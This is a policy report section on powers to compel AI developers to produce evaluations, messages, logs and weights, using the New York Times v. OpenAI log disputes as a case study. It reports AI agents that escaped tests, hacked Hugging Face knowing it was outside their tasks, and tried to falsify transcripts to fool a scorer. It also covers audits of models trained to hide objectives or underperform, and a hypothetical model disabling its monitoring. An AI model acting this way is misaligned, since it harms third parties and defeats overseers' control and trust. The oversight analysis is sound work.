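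One of the Commission's arguments, which it gave to Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, is that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. This argument works quite well for a model that the company later sells, because the company can hardly assess the risks without looking at how the model behaved in tests. It works badly for the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission's claim is therefore strongest for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

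An unnamed Commission official made a different argument to Euronews. The official said that the Commission won't enforce the act in the testing phase, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that Euronews found effects on customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy, but the text of the act gives it little support. The exemption for testing doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines that as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to hack Hugging Face.

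Perhaps a company puts a system into service when it starts using it for its own work. That reading would bring much internal deployment under the act, though not the tests before it. But the definition refers to own use "in the Union", and both companies do much of their development in the United States. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, partly because the act is product legislation focused on putting things on the market.

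The Commission has already acted on its broader view. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required under the act when its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI did report the later incident with the German wiki, so it doesn't seem to have relied on the exemption every time. But a cautious company might report an incident without conceding that it had to.

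Scannell's reading seems better for a research model that never leaves the company. But before anyone can apply either reading, the Commission needs facts such as which models took part, whether the company meant to sell them and whom they reached in Europe. It can make a reasonable case for demanding those facts even if it later cannot punish anyone. A legislature drafting a new power could avoid the dispute by making the duty depend on training a model above a certain size, whether or not anyone sells it.

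### The FTC's demands

The FTC's demands must instead relate to conduct that may be unfair or deceptive to consumers. On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). That account relies on one unnamed source who spoke to Axios, but an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and their consumer-protection purpose in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which says the investigation began in the summer.

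If a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own staff were recording failures, the FTC would need both the marketing and the incident records to prove deception. A deception theory is less useful for a research model that no customer ever used. An unfairness case requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and the immediate victim in July was another company. These limits matter less during an investigation, where the legal threshold is low, but they could matter a good deal if the agency later tried to impose safety requirements on internal models.

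The agency also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations, which Stanciuc doesn't name. Articles 91 and 92 give the EU no equivalent of either power. The agency could use testimony to test OpenAI's explanation that its leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. A demand to METR or Redwood, for example, might produce the investigators' private report to OpenAI, which quoted far more of the agents' reasoning than the public version.

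The agency had sent demands to AI developers before. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and a bug that had exposed users' data. That November, the commission adopted a resolution authorizing compulsory demands in AI investigations for ten years, so staff don't have to seek a new resolution each time. It then used its power to order special reports from five companies in January 2024, about investments and partnerships between cloud firms and AI developers, and from seven companies in September 2025, about companion chatbots. All of these inquiries used consumer or competition law, and none was about models escaping from tests.

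### Reports to American governments

The United States briefly had a federal scheme designed for frontier models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from companies developing powerful models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* sets out what the reports had to cover:

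- how the company trained its models and secured the process
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous

The government asked who had the weights but did not ask for the weights themselves. Its authority came mainly from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials had mostly used the section for occasional surveys of defense-related industries, and the last survey on AI was in 1994. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the main public arguments against the scheme's legality are weak, but it accepts that an open-ended duty to report in peacetime was unusual. No court settled whether the scheme was legal. It lapsed when President Trump revoked the order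 in January 2025, as can happen to any power that depends on one president's order.

In October 2026 the federal government issued another reporting instruction. Stanciuc notes that the Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up by Trump, told companies to report rogue behavior by their models immediately and fix it. A task force cannot create penalties by itself, so the instruction is only as strong as the statutes other agencies can use to support it. It may help that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the task force. The FTC might send a civil investigative demand to a company that failed to report.

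State law is more durable. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal deployment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it sets the deadline for reporting incidents at 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

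SB 53 gives California no special right to see the files behind a developer's summary. If the state suspects a report is false, the attorney general can use a general power to issue subpoenas in investigations, much as the FTC relies on consumer law. But someone has to suspect it first, and a summary written by the developer is unlikely to arouse suspicion.

### Bills in Congress

Some proposals before Congress go much further than existing law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a system without taking part in the program. If Congress enacted the bill, the United States would have a clearer claim to weights than the EU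 does, because the statute would name them explicitly. Neither this bill nor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate House bill, binds any developer, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has no statutory power to demand access to them. It examines what developers agree to provide, which can be a lot when relations are good. But the institute has the same weakness as the investigators at OpenAI, because the company decides which models and records they see.

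China requires providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Interim measures in force since August 2023 also let officials inspecting a service make the provider explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how people labeled it and how the algorithm works. The provider must give the officials technical and data support. The measures exclude organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal research models either.

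### What the powers leave out

The table lists the main powers, with the one bill whose terms would change the picture most.

| Law and status | Artifact | Trigger | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 (in force) | Required documentation, plus other information needed to assess compliance | A written request from the Commission | The model's provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 (in force) | The model, including weights, code, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access | Insufficient answers under Article 91, or a suspected systemic risk | The model's provider |
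| FTC civil investigative demand (in force) | Documents, written answers, testimony | Reason to believe that someone may hold relevant material | Anyone, including suppliers and outside testers |
| Defense Production Act reporting (lapsed in 2025) | Reports on training, security of weights and red-teaming | Developing a powerful model, or planning to | Developers |
| Super Intelligence Force instruction (October 2026) | Notice of rogue behavior | An incident | AI companies |
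| California SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, model reports, risk summaries, incident reports | A release, a quarterly date or an incident | Mainly large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework and incident reports | Chiefly an incident, within 72 hours | Large developers |
| UK AI Security Institute (no statute) | Whatever the developer offers | Agreement | Willing developers |
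| China's interim measures (in force) | Security assessment, algorithm filing, explanations of training data | A public service, or an official inspection | Service providers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Code, training data and weights | A request from the Department of Energy | Developers of advanced systems |

The largest gap in these powers concerns models that a company uses only internally. The EU's authority over them is in dispute, the FTC has to identify a consumer who might have been harmed, and China's rules apply only to services offered to the public. California requires developers to summarize the risks from internal use, but developers decide what goes into the summaries. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was used only internally, so nearly every regime's powers over it are at their weakest.

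The strongest powers also have different limits. The Commission can demand the weights and the machines that run them, but Articles 91 and 92 let it make demands only of the provider, not of a cloud company storing old checkpoints or an evaluator with its own copy of the test results. The FTC can send demands to all three and question them under oath, but its statute may not cover a working model.

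The FTC can obtain a company's internal messages if it describes them well enough, while the Commission has to argue that they are necessary to assess compliance. None of the reporting schemes requires a company to hand them over, so a state official who receives a reassuring summary has no routine way to check whether the company's engineers agreed with it.

Most of these powers also depend on an authority already knowing what to look for. An incident report can start an investigation only if the developer files one, and a request under Article 91 has to specify what information the Commission wants. Regulators may not know that an internal model exists. The FTC could ask a company to list its models, and the Commission could try the same under Article 91, but neither power requires a developer to keep such a list before it is asked.

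## Evaluations, internal messages and logs

Whichever power an oversight body uses, it should usually start by requesting the developer's test records, what its staff wrote about the results, and the logs of what its models did. Most of these records are less dangerous to hold than model weights. They can also help show whether the company knew about a problem before outsiders did, which is usually what an investigator wants to know first.

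### Evaluations

An evaluation measures what a model can do, or how often it does something it shouldn't. Published safety reports tend to give the result as a score, which depends on choices the report may leave out, such as how long the model had for each task, which tools it could use and how many attempts it got. Charnock and colleagues note that the harder tests of AI agents are difficult to run reliably and need careful choices of method. They give this as a reason frequent reporting could be a burden, but it is also a reason to distrust a score reported without these details.

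A developer can also run a test many times and publish one result. Suppose a company has promised to release a model only if it disables its own monitoring in fewer than 5 of 100 test tasks. The company runs the test five times on the same version of the model, with these invented results:

| Run | Time limit per task | Tasks | Times the model disabled its monitoring | What the company did with the result |
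|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 100 | 7 | Kept it internal |
| 2 | 1 hour | 100 | 6 | Kept it internal |
| 3 | 1 hour | 100 | 3 | Published it |
| 4 | 8 hours | 100 | 19 | Kept it internal |
| 5 | 8 hours | 40 | 11 | Abandoned the run |

The safety report truthfully states that the model disabled its monitoring in 3 of 100 tasks, which is within the limit. But across the three one-hour runs, it did so in 16 of 300 tasks (5.3%), which is over the limit. With eight hours per task, it did so in 30 of 140 (21%). Someone who read only the report would not know that the model disables its monitoring much more often when it has longer to work.

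This can happen without anyone lying. If a model's true failure rate is 6%, a single run of 100 tasks has about a 28% chance of coming in under the limit. The chance that at least one run does is about 62% with three runs and 80% with five. A team that keeps adjusting a test until the result looks sensible will probably get a pass eventually.

Some discarded runs deserve to be discarded. Perhaps run 5 ended because a server failed, in which case the company was right to leave it out, and an investigator needs to see the reason that somebody wrote down at the time. The version of the model matters too, because without it the company could say that run 3 had tested a newer and safer model. A demand for evaluations should therefore cover:

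- an index of every run of the test since a given date, including runs that somebody stopped early, with the reasons
- the result and transcript for each task, and the scoring rules in force at the time
- the prompts, time limits, tools and other settings
- an identifier for the exact version tested, and for the version released
- every dated draft of the published safety report, with the comments on it

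Drafts can show who removed a worrying result from a report. But authors also change drafts for good reasons. Wijk and colleagues had already given OpenAI two versions of their report on the Hugging Face attack when they discovered that they had misread "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages. They thought it meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. Anyone comparing their drafts would find substantial changes with an innocent explanation, so overseers should ask why something was deleted before accusing anyone.

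Evaluation records are fairly easy to hand over, since the developer's software already produces most of them. The bigger problem is the risk of a leak. Test questions about weapons or hacking could help someone with bad intentions, and a test loses its value if its questions get into the training data of later models.

Finding out which evaluations exist can be harder than copying them. The *New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. According to their motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), they first came across the name Project Giraffe in a list of search terms attached to a June 2024 email. The project was an internal effort that included tests of whether OpenAI's models reproduced copyrighted text. When the publishers later asked for its evaluations, OpenAI's lawyer told the court that the evaluations addressed "a different question",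 though a "closely related" one. An oversight body should ask developers to list their internal evaluation projects by name, and should define the tests it wants by subject so that developers can't withhold them for addressing a slightly different research question.

### Internal messages and decision records

Test results can show that a model was dangerous, but not that anyone in charge had read them. Messages, minutes and sign-offs can show who knew, when they knew and why they went ahead. These records matter most when the law punishes deliberate or reckless conduct more heavily than a mistake.

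Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". This matters in the publishers' lawsuit because OpenAI's defense is fair use, and one of the factors courts weigh is whether the new use harms the market for the original work. Chat logs could not have shown that the person running the product expected it to replace what publishers sell. But the message is one executive's opinion, and the publishers need other evidence to prove that readers actually stopped visiting news sites.

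A finished report usually leaves out disagreement. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff allowed a suspicious test run to continue. Their messages would show whether anyone objected and whether anyone was in a hurry for the results.

The most practical way to demand messages is to start from a decision, such as the approval to release a model or restart a test. The oversight body can ask the company to name everyone who took part, then demand the risk assessment, the minutes, the sign-off and what those people wrote to one another in the surrounding days. If those records mention an earlier warning, the body can then demand the records of that warning. Producing everything that fifty people wrote in a year would take months, because lawyers have to check each message for privilege, and most of the messages would be irrelevant or private. A narrow demand also gives most employees less reason to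 stop writing things down.

The demand should also cover informal records such as personal journals, which a demand limited to company email would miss. In March 2026, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the publishers' case, ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers knew to ask for the journal because it had surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) explains.

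### Logs

Logs record what models did and who had access to them. Transcripts are the most informative kind. Hugging Face could see from its own servers that agents had broken in, but the agents' written reasoning showed they had recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

The transcripts also showed why the agents tried to falsify them. The agents had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that they had exploited a program, and they thought the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would want to know about this mistaken belief, which a summary of the damage would not reveal.

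A safety report may say that a developer monitors its agents, while records of monitoring alerts show how the company responded to each warning, including how long it waited, who closed it and on what grounds. Access records show which people and agents reached a system, and when. In the OpenAI investigation, a large share of two batches of agents stopped at the same point early on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why. Access records might have explained it. Records from the machines that ran the agents would probably show whether a person had stopped them or they had reached a limit.

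A demand for logs should cover the original timestamps, an identifier for each agent or account, and an explanation of the format. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct their timestamps. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs, so an oversight body may also need an engineer to answer questions.

An oversight body can sensibly demand every log from an incident that lasted a week on one system, but it will have to take a sample for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The right sample size depends on how rare the behavior is. If it appears in one conversation in a million, a random sample of a million conversations has a 37% chance of containing no example. With five million, the chance falls below 1%. A demand for millions of logs can therefore be reasonable, though it affects many people who have done nothing wrong.

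### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The publishers' case is the fullest test so far of how much log data a court will make an AI developer hand over. The *Times* sued in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced its articles. In May 2024, the publishers asked for logs of conversations related to their work. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its logs. In its first objection to the eventual order, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations for long-term storage, leaving only a few details searchable, such as the date.

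While the two sides argued, OpenAI continued to delete conversations under its usual policies. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop this. OpenAI answered that it had no technology for preserving only the conversations that referred to their articles. On 13 May, Judge Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered nearly all conversations because OpenAI could not pick out the relevant ones.

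The order covered even supposedly temporary chats, as well as outputs to paying API customers that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Willison called it "very worrying" for that reason in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Wang refused within days to reconsider or narrow it, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). In June, Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews her decisions, kept the order in force despite OpenAI's privacy concerns, Law360 reports. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended in October, after about five months.

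The parties still dispute whether OpenAI obeyed. The publishers allege that it kept deleting data, and that more than a million of the conversations they had selected for a sample disappeared. Judge Wang said in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about compliance with her order.

#### From 1.4 billion logs to 20 million

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June 2025. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million but later accepted OpenAI's figure. In August they gave the company a list of the conversations they wanted.

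The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their claims about copying. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, or 14,000 to 84,000 in 1.4 billion. Because so small a share would be relevant, the publishers wanted a very large number of logs, and OpenAI thought the request outrageous.

In October, the two sides discovered that OpenAI intended to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, while the publishers expected all 20 million. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never meant to produce the logs it had spent time and money de-identifying, and that neither explanation boded well for it. OpenAI maintains that there was no agreement to break.

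Her reasoning on relevance is useful for any oversight body that needs a sample of conversations. In her view, conversations containing copied articles bear on the publishers' claims, and the rest bear on OpenAI's defense because they show what else people do with ChatGPT. This seems right, because measuring how often a model misbehaves requires also counting the occasions when it doesn't.

#### The objections

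OpenAI's best argument, made in its updated objection (OpenAI, 2025), was that a conversation about someone's immigration status or finances is still private after de-identification software has removed the name. The users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. The company also noted that Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over its staff's chat logs, and asked why journalists' conversations should get more protection than everyone else's.

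There was also a risk that somebody could identify the users. In arguing against the *Times*, OpenAI cited a 2006 case in which AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymized users, and two of the newspaper's reporters published a story identifying one of them from her searches.

OpenAI proposed instead to find relevant conversations by using search terms and matching runs of words from the publishers' articles. For the other conversations, the publishers would get only descriptive data, such as topic labels. In *Nichols v. Noom*, a precedent that helped OpenAI, a judge told the parties to search a weight-loss company's chat logs first and produce only the relevant ones. The publishers objected that negotiating over search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. In a letter to the court, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext.

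Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling that protected wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT's users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had voluntarily given their words to the company. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

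Wang had also cited a case in which music publishers obtained five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered them, so that court never had to weigh the privacy of Anthropic's users. The episode shows developers that what one of them concedes may later be used to justify demands on a rival.

#### What arrived

OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended and about 20 months after the publishers had first asked for logs.

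The second version of the sample still had gaps. OpenAI had substituted other conversations for the deleted ones and for 731,402 more that it said it had lost to a processing error. The publishers say the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. The sample covered only consumer chats. The publishers say that OpenAI had destroyed nearly all of its API logs and had said it did not control its business customers' logs.

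OpenAI turned out to have other collections already. In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. The publishers say that OpenAI had assembled and de-identified 78 million of them by June 2023, before the publishers sued. In May 2026, after opposing the request for months, OpenAI said that this collection had been available since April 2025 on a machine it had set up for the publishers to inspect training data. Whether OpenAI had hidden the collection or lost track of it, the two sides had spent months negotiating over a sample without a list of what already existed. An oversight body should ask for an inventory of log collections before it negotiates how many conversations to take.

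In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million conversations and by finding that ChatGPT's logs contained substantial copying. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs when it had already done so. Their motion relies heavily on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had signed five sworn declarations. Wang had ordered him to testify a second time because he was poorly prepared the first time. Many of the key passages are blacked out in the public version.

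OpenAI says the publishers are trying to "rewrite history" and that it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argues the sanctions motion treats routine practices as misconduct. The motion appears to be still pending, and the main case is also unresolved. In early November, both sides were waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

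### How much log data to demand

The publishers won the dispute over the 20 million logs, but OpenAI's privacy argument was stronger than the result suggests. If a question has a clear search target, such as the text of known articles, an oversight body should search the logs first and take only the matches, plus a small random sample to check what the search missed. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it provided the logs under controls meant to prevent the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. These controls are better than handing over a copy, but they still let outsiders read strangers' conversations.

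Searching works much less well for the behavior that worries AI overseers most. When agents set up a message board, nobody knew in advance what words they would use, and OpenAI's own first search for relevant transcripts missed most of the activity. In such cases, the oversight body needs all the logs from the affected systems. Because the agents in that incident were running tests inside the company, their transcripts contained no customers' secrets, and the privacy objection that OpenAI made on behalf of ChatGPT users would have been weak.

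The volume of logs is a weaker objection than it sounds. Monaco estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. Retrieving and decompressing the logs took more work, and the public documents omit the cost. But the legal dispute seems to have caused much more of the delay than the computing.

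The incentive to log less is harder to address. US courts can penalize a company that loses records after it should have known they might be relevant to a lawsuit, and if the company destroyed them on purpose, can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to it. Courts have no similar remedy against a company that never kept the records, so a developer that expects legal trouble is safer with short retention periods. There is no public evidence that any developer has cut back its logging because of the ChatGPT dispute. Developers also have a reason to keep transcripts of their own agents, even if they delete customers' chats as soon as they can, because they need the transcripts to find faults and catch misbehavior.

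## Weights, source code and training data

Test results, messages and logs only record the past, so an oversight body that wants to know how a model would behave in a new situation has to run the model, and sometimes look inside it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that an outside regulator typically begins with only a model's inputs, outputs and visible behavior, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to go deeper. A compulsory demand can replace that cooperation. But deeper access costs more and makes theft easier, and the regulation that lets the European Commission demand weights also requires the access to suit the evaluation's objectives. An oversight body should therefore first decide what question it needs to answer, then demand the least access likely to answer it.

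### The ladder of access

Researchers often describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about the middle term. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and tool records of a deployed model but none of its internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the same term for partial access to the internals. A developer could answer a demand for "grey-box access" with whichever it minded less, so the demand should describe the access in plain terms. There are six main levels, and each usually includes the ones before it:

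1. Outputs only. The oversight body sends the model prompts and reads the replies.
2. Output probabilities. It also sees how likely the model considered each possible next word.
3. Internal activations. These are the numbers that each layer of the network computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply.
4. Fine-tuning. The oversight body trains the model a little further on its own examples, perhaps to find out whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it.
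5. Full weights. It can use any method it likes, including altering the model.
6. Weights plus training data. It can also try to trace a behavior to the material that taught it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any informative audit needs at least the system's outputs, which are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The commercial product is a poor source of outputs because its filters can hide what the model is able to do and its rate limits may prevent the auditor from running enough tests. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI capped the number of queries the newspaper could make to inspect the model and charged retail prices for more, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024). An oversight body can avoid these problems by demanding a version of the model without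 refusal training, filters or a query cap. Charnock and colleagues still count that as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only outputs.

Output probabilities help auditors measure rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who has the probabilities and already knows the wording of the reply can calculate its likelihood from a single run. This method works less well when the same behavior can take thousands of forms, as most misconduct by agents can.

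*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than access to a model's outputs. Outputs alone have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior. Fine-tuning a model gives evaluators a better estimate of the most harm it could do, but it also leaves them with data and methods that would help someone remove the safeguards.

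### What looking inside adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access helps with three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out each audit. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it got, and how large the probe was, which stood in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

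In the first audit, the probe estimated the fairness gap of 1,650 small classifiers, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. A regulator investigating discrimination can get most of what it needs by querying the model more. If a model approves about half of all applicants, comparing the groups with 100 queries, split evenly between them, gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 queries, the standard error falls to 1 point.

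The second audit simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect these swaps. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on how well it separated fake responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Adding the number behind the prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.69, so internal access was necessary in this audit but far from sufficient.

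The third audit tested whether the probe could distinguish lies from honest replies in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's grade by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer and 100 transcripts, the probe reached 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With the layer and all 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. Full access added more for some models than others, with gains of 0.21 for Mistral's model and only 0.08 for Google's.

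Those figures are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model was told to deceive. On other kinds, the average grade fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where the models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the probes for two models did no better than chance. Extra training transcripts often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Before an oversight body ran a lie detector on a frontier model's activations, it would have to show that the detector worked on the kind of lie at issue, and it would rarely have enough confirmed examples to do so.

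The classifiers in the first two audits had fewer than 1,000 parameters and took five numbers as input. They are enough to show that extra queries can't recover information that the outputs don't contain, which should be true of a model of any size. An overseer can't use them to estimate how many queries or layers a frontier model would require, and even the four language models differed a good deal from one another. The simulated developer also didn't try very hard to mislead the auditor, since it never faked activations or connected the auditor to a safer model. The auditor's access went no further than activations, so the experiment provides no evidence about fine-tuning, weights or training data.

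### Finding a hidden objective

The evidence on weights and training data comes mainly from a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the weights and the training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed could only query the model.

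This is weak support for a strong conclusion, because there was only one restricted team and a difference in skill or luck could explain the result. If one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted one. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because the successful teams had both. However, a second game supports the same conclusion, since auditors limited to outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

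Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment themselves. They gave each of 56 versions of an open 70-billion-parameter model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behavior with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

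The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and none used the model's internals. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. The target model then had to continue raw text, finish a reply the investigator had started, or write the user's side of the conversation. Tools that read or altered the internals helped with the easier models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than plain chat. An oversight body should therefore demand an interface that allows these prompting techniques, which a public chat window usually doesn't, before it demands weights.

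This result calls for caution for several reasons. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in giving regulators an interface rather than its weights, although the researchers released the models and code for others to check. The investigator was a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often misread the output of the internal tools. On one target, it had evidence of internal features related to programming tests but still failed to work out that the target was cheating on them. A stronger investigator might get more from the same access. The researchers also planted the behaviors through narrow extra training, and behaviors planted this way may leave clearer traces than traits that develop gradually.

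The AI investigator never had the training data, unlike the successful human teams. The data may explain much of those teams' success in 2025. Neither experiment tested this, but that possibility is a reason for an overseer looking for a hidden objective to demand the post-training data along with any access to the weights.

### Inspection or a copy

An oversight body that needs the weights can use in-place inspection, examining them on the developer's own systems without taking a copy. It can also have the developer install a copy at a secure site that a third party runs. The most intrusive option is handover, in which the oversight body receives and keeps a copy.

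| | In-place inspection | Secure third-party site | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | Good, if the developer cannot interfere with the tests or change the model between visits | Good, because the copy stays fixed and several authorities can test it | Highest, because the oversight body can repeat a test years later |
| Theft risk | Lowest, since the weights stay where they are | Thieves have a second place to attack | Thieves have a second place to attack for as long as the copy exists |
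| Dependence on the developer's staff | High throughout | Mainly during installation | Low once the model runs, which may take the developer's own software |
| Computing cost | The developer has the machines already | The site needs suitable machines | The oversight body needs suitable machines |

An agency without access to a data center could not use the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3, even if the developer handed them over. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so loading them requires 20 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Loading a snapshot from which full training could resume, at about 39 terabytes, would require nearly 490. Fine-tuning can take far less memory than full training, because an auditor can train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

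In-place inspection does not remove the risk of theft. Outsiders can infer a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the model's output, might even help someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, limits on what each evaluator can see, and a log of everything the evaluators do. The Commission can have such logging turned off so that the developer can't follow the investigation. Alternatively, an independent custodian could keep the log and open it only if there is evidence of a leak.

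The inspectors also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers set those time limits to fit their releases. An oversight body has no such reason to hurry and should specify the length of access in its demand.

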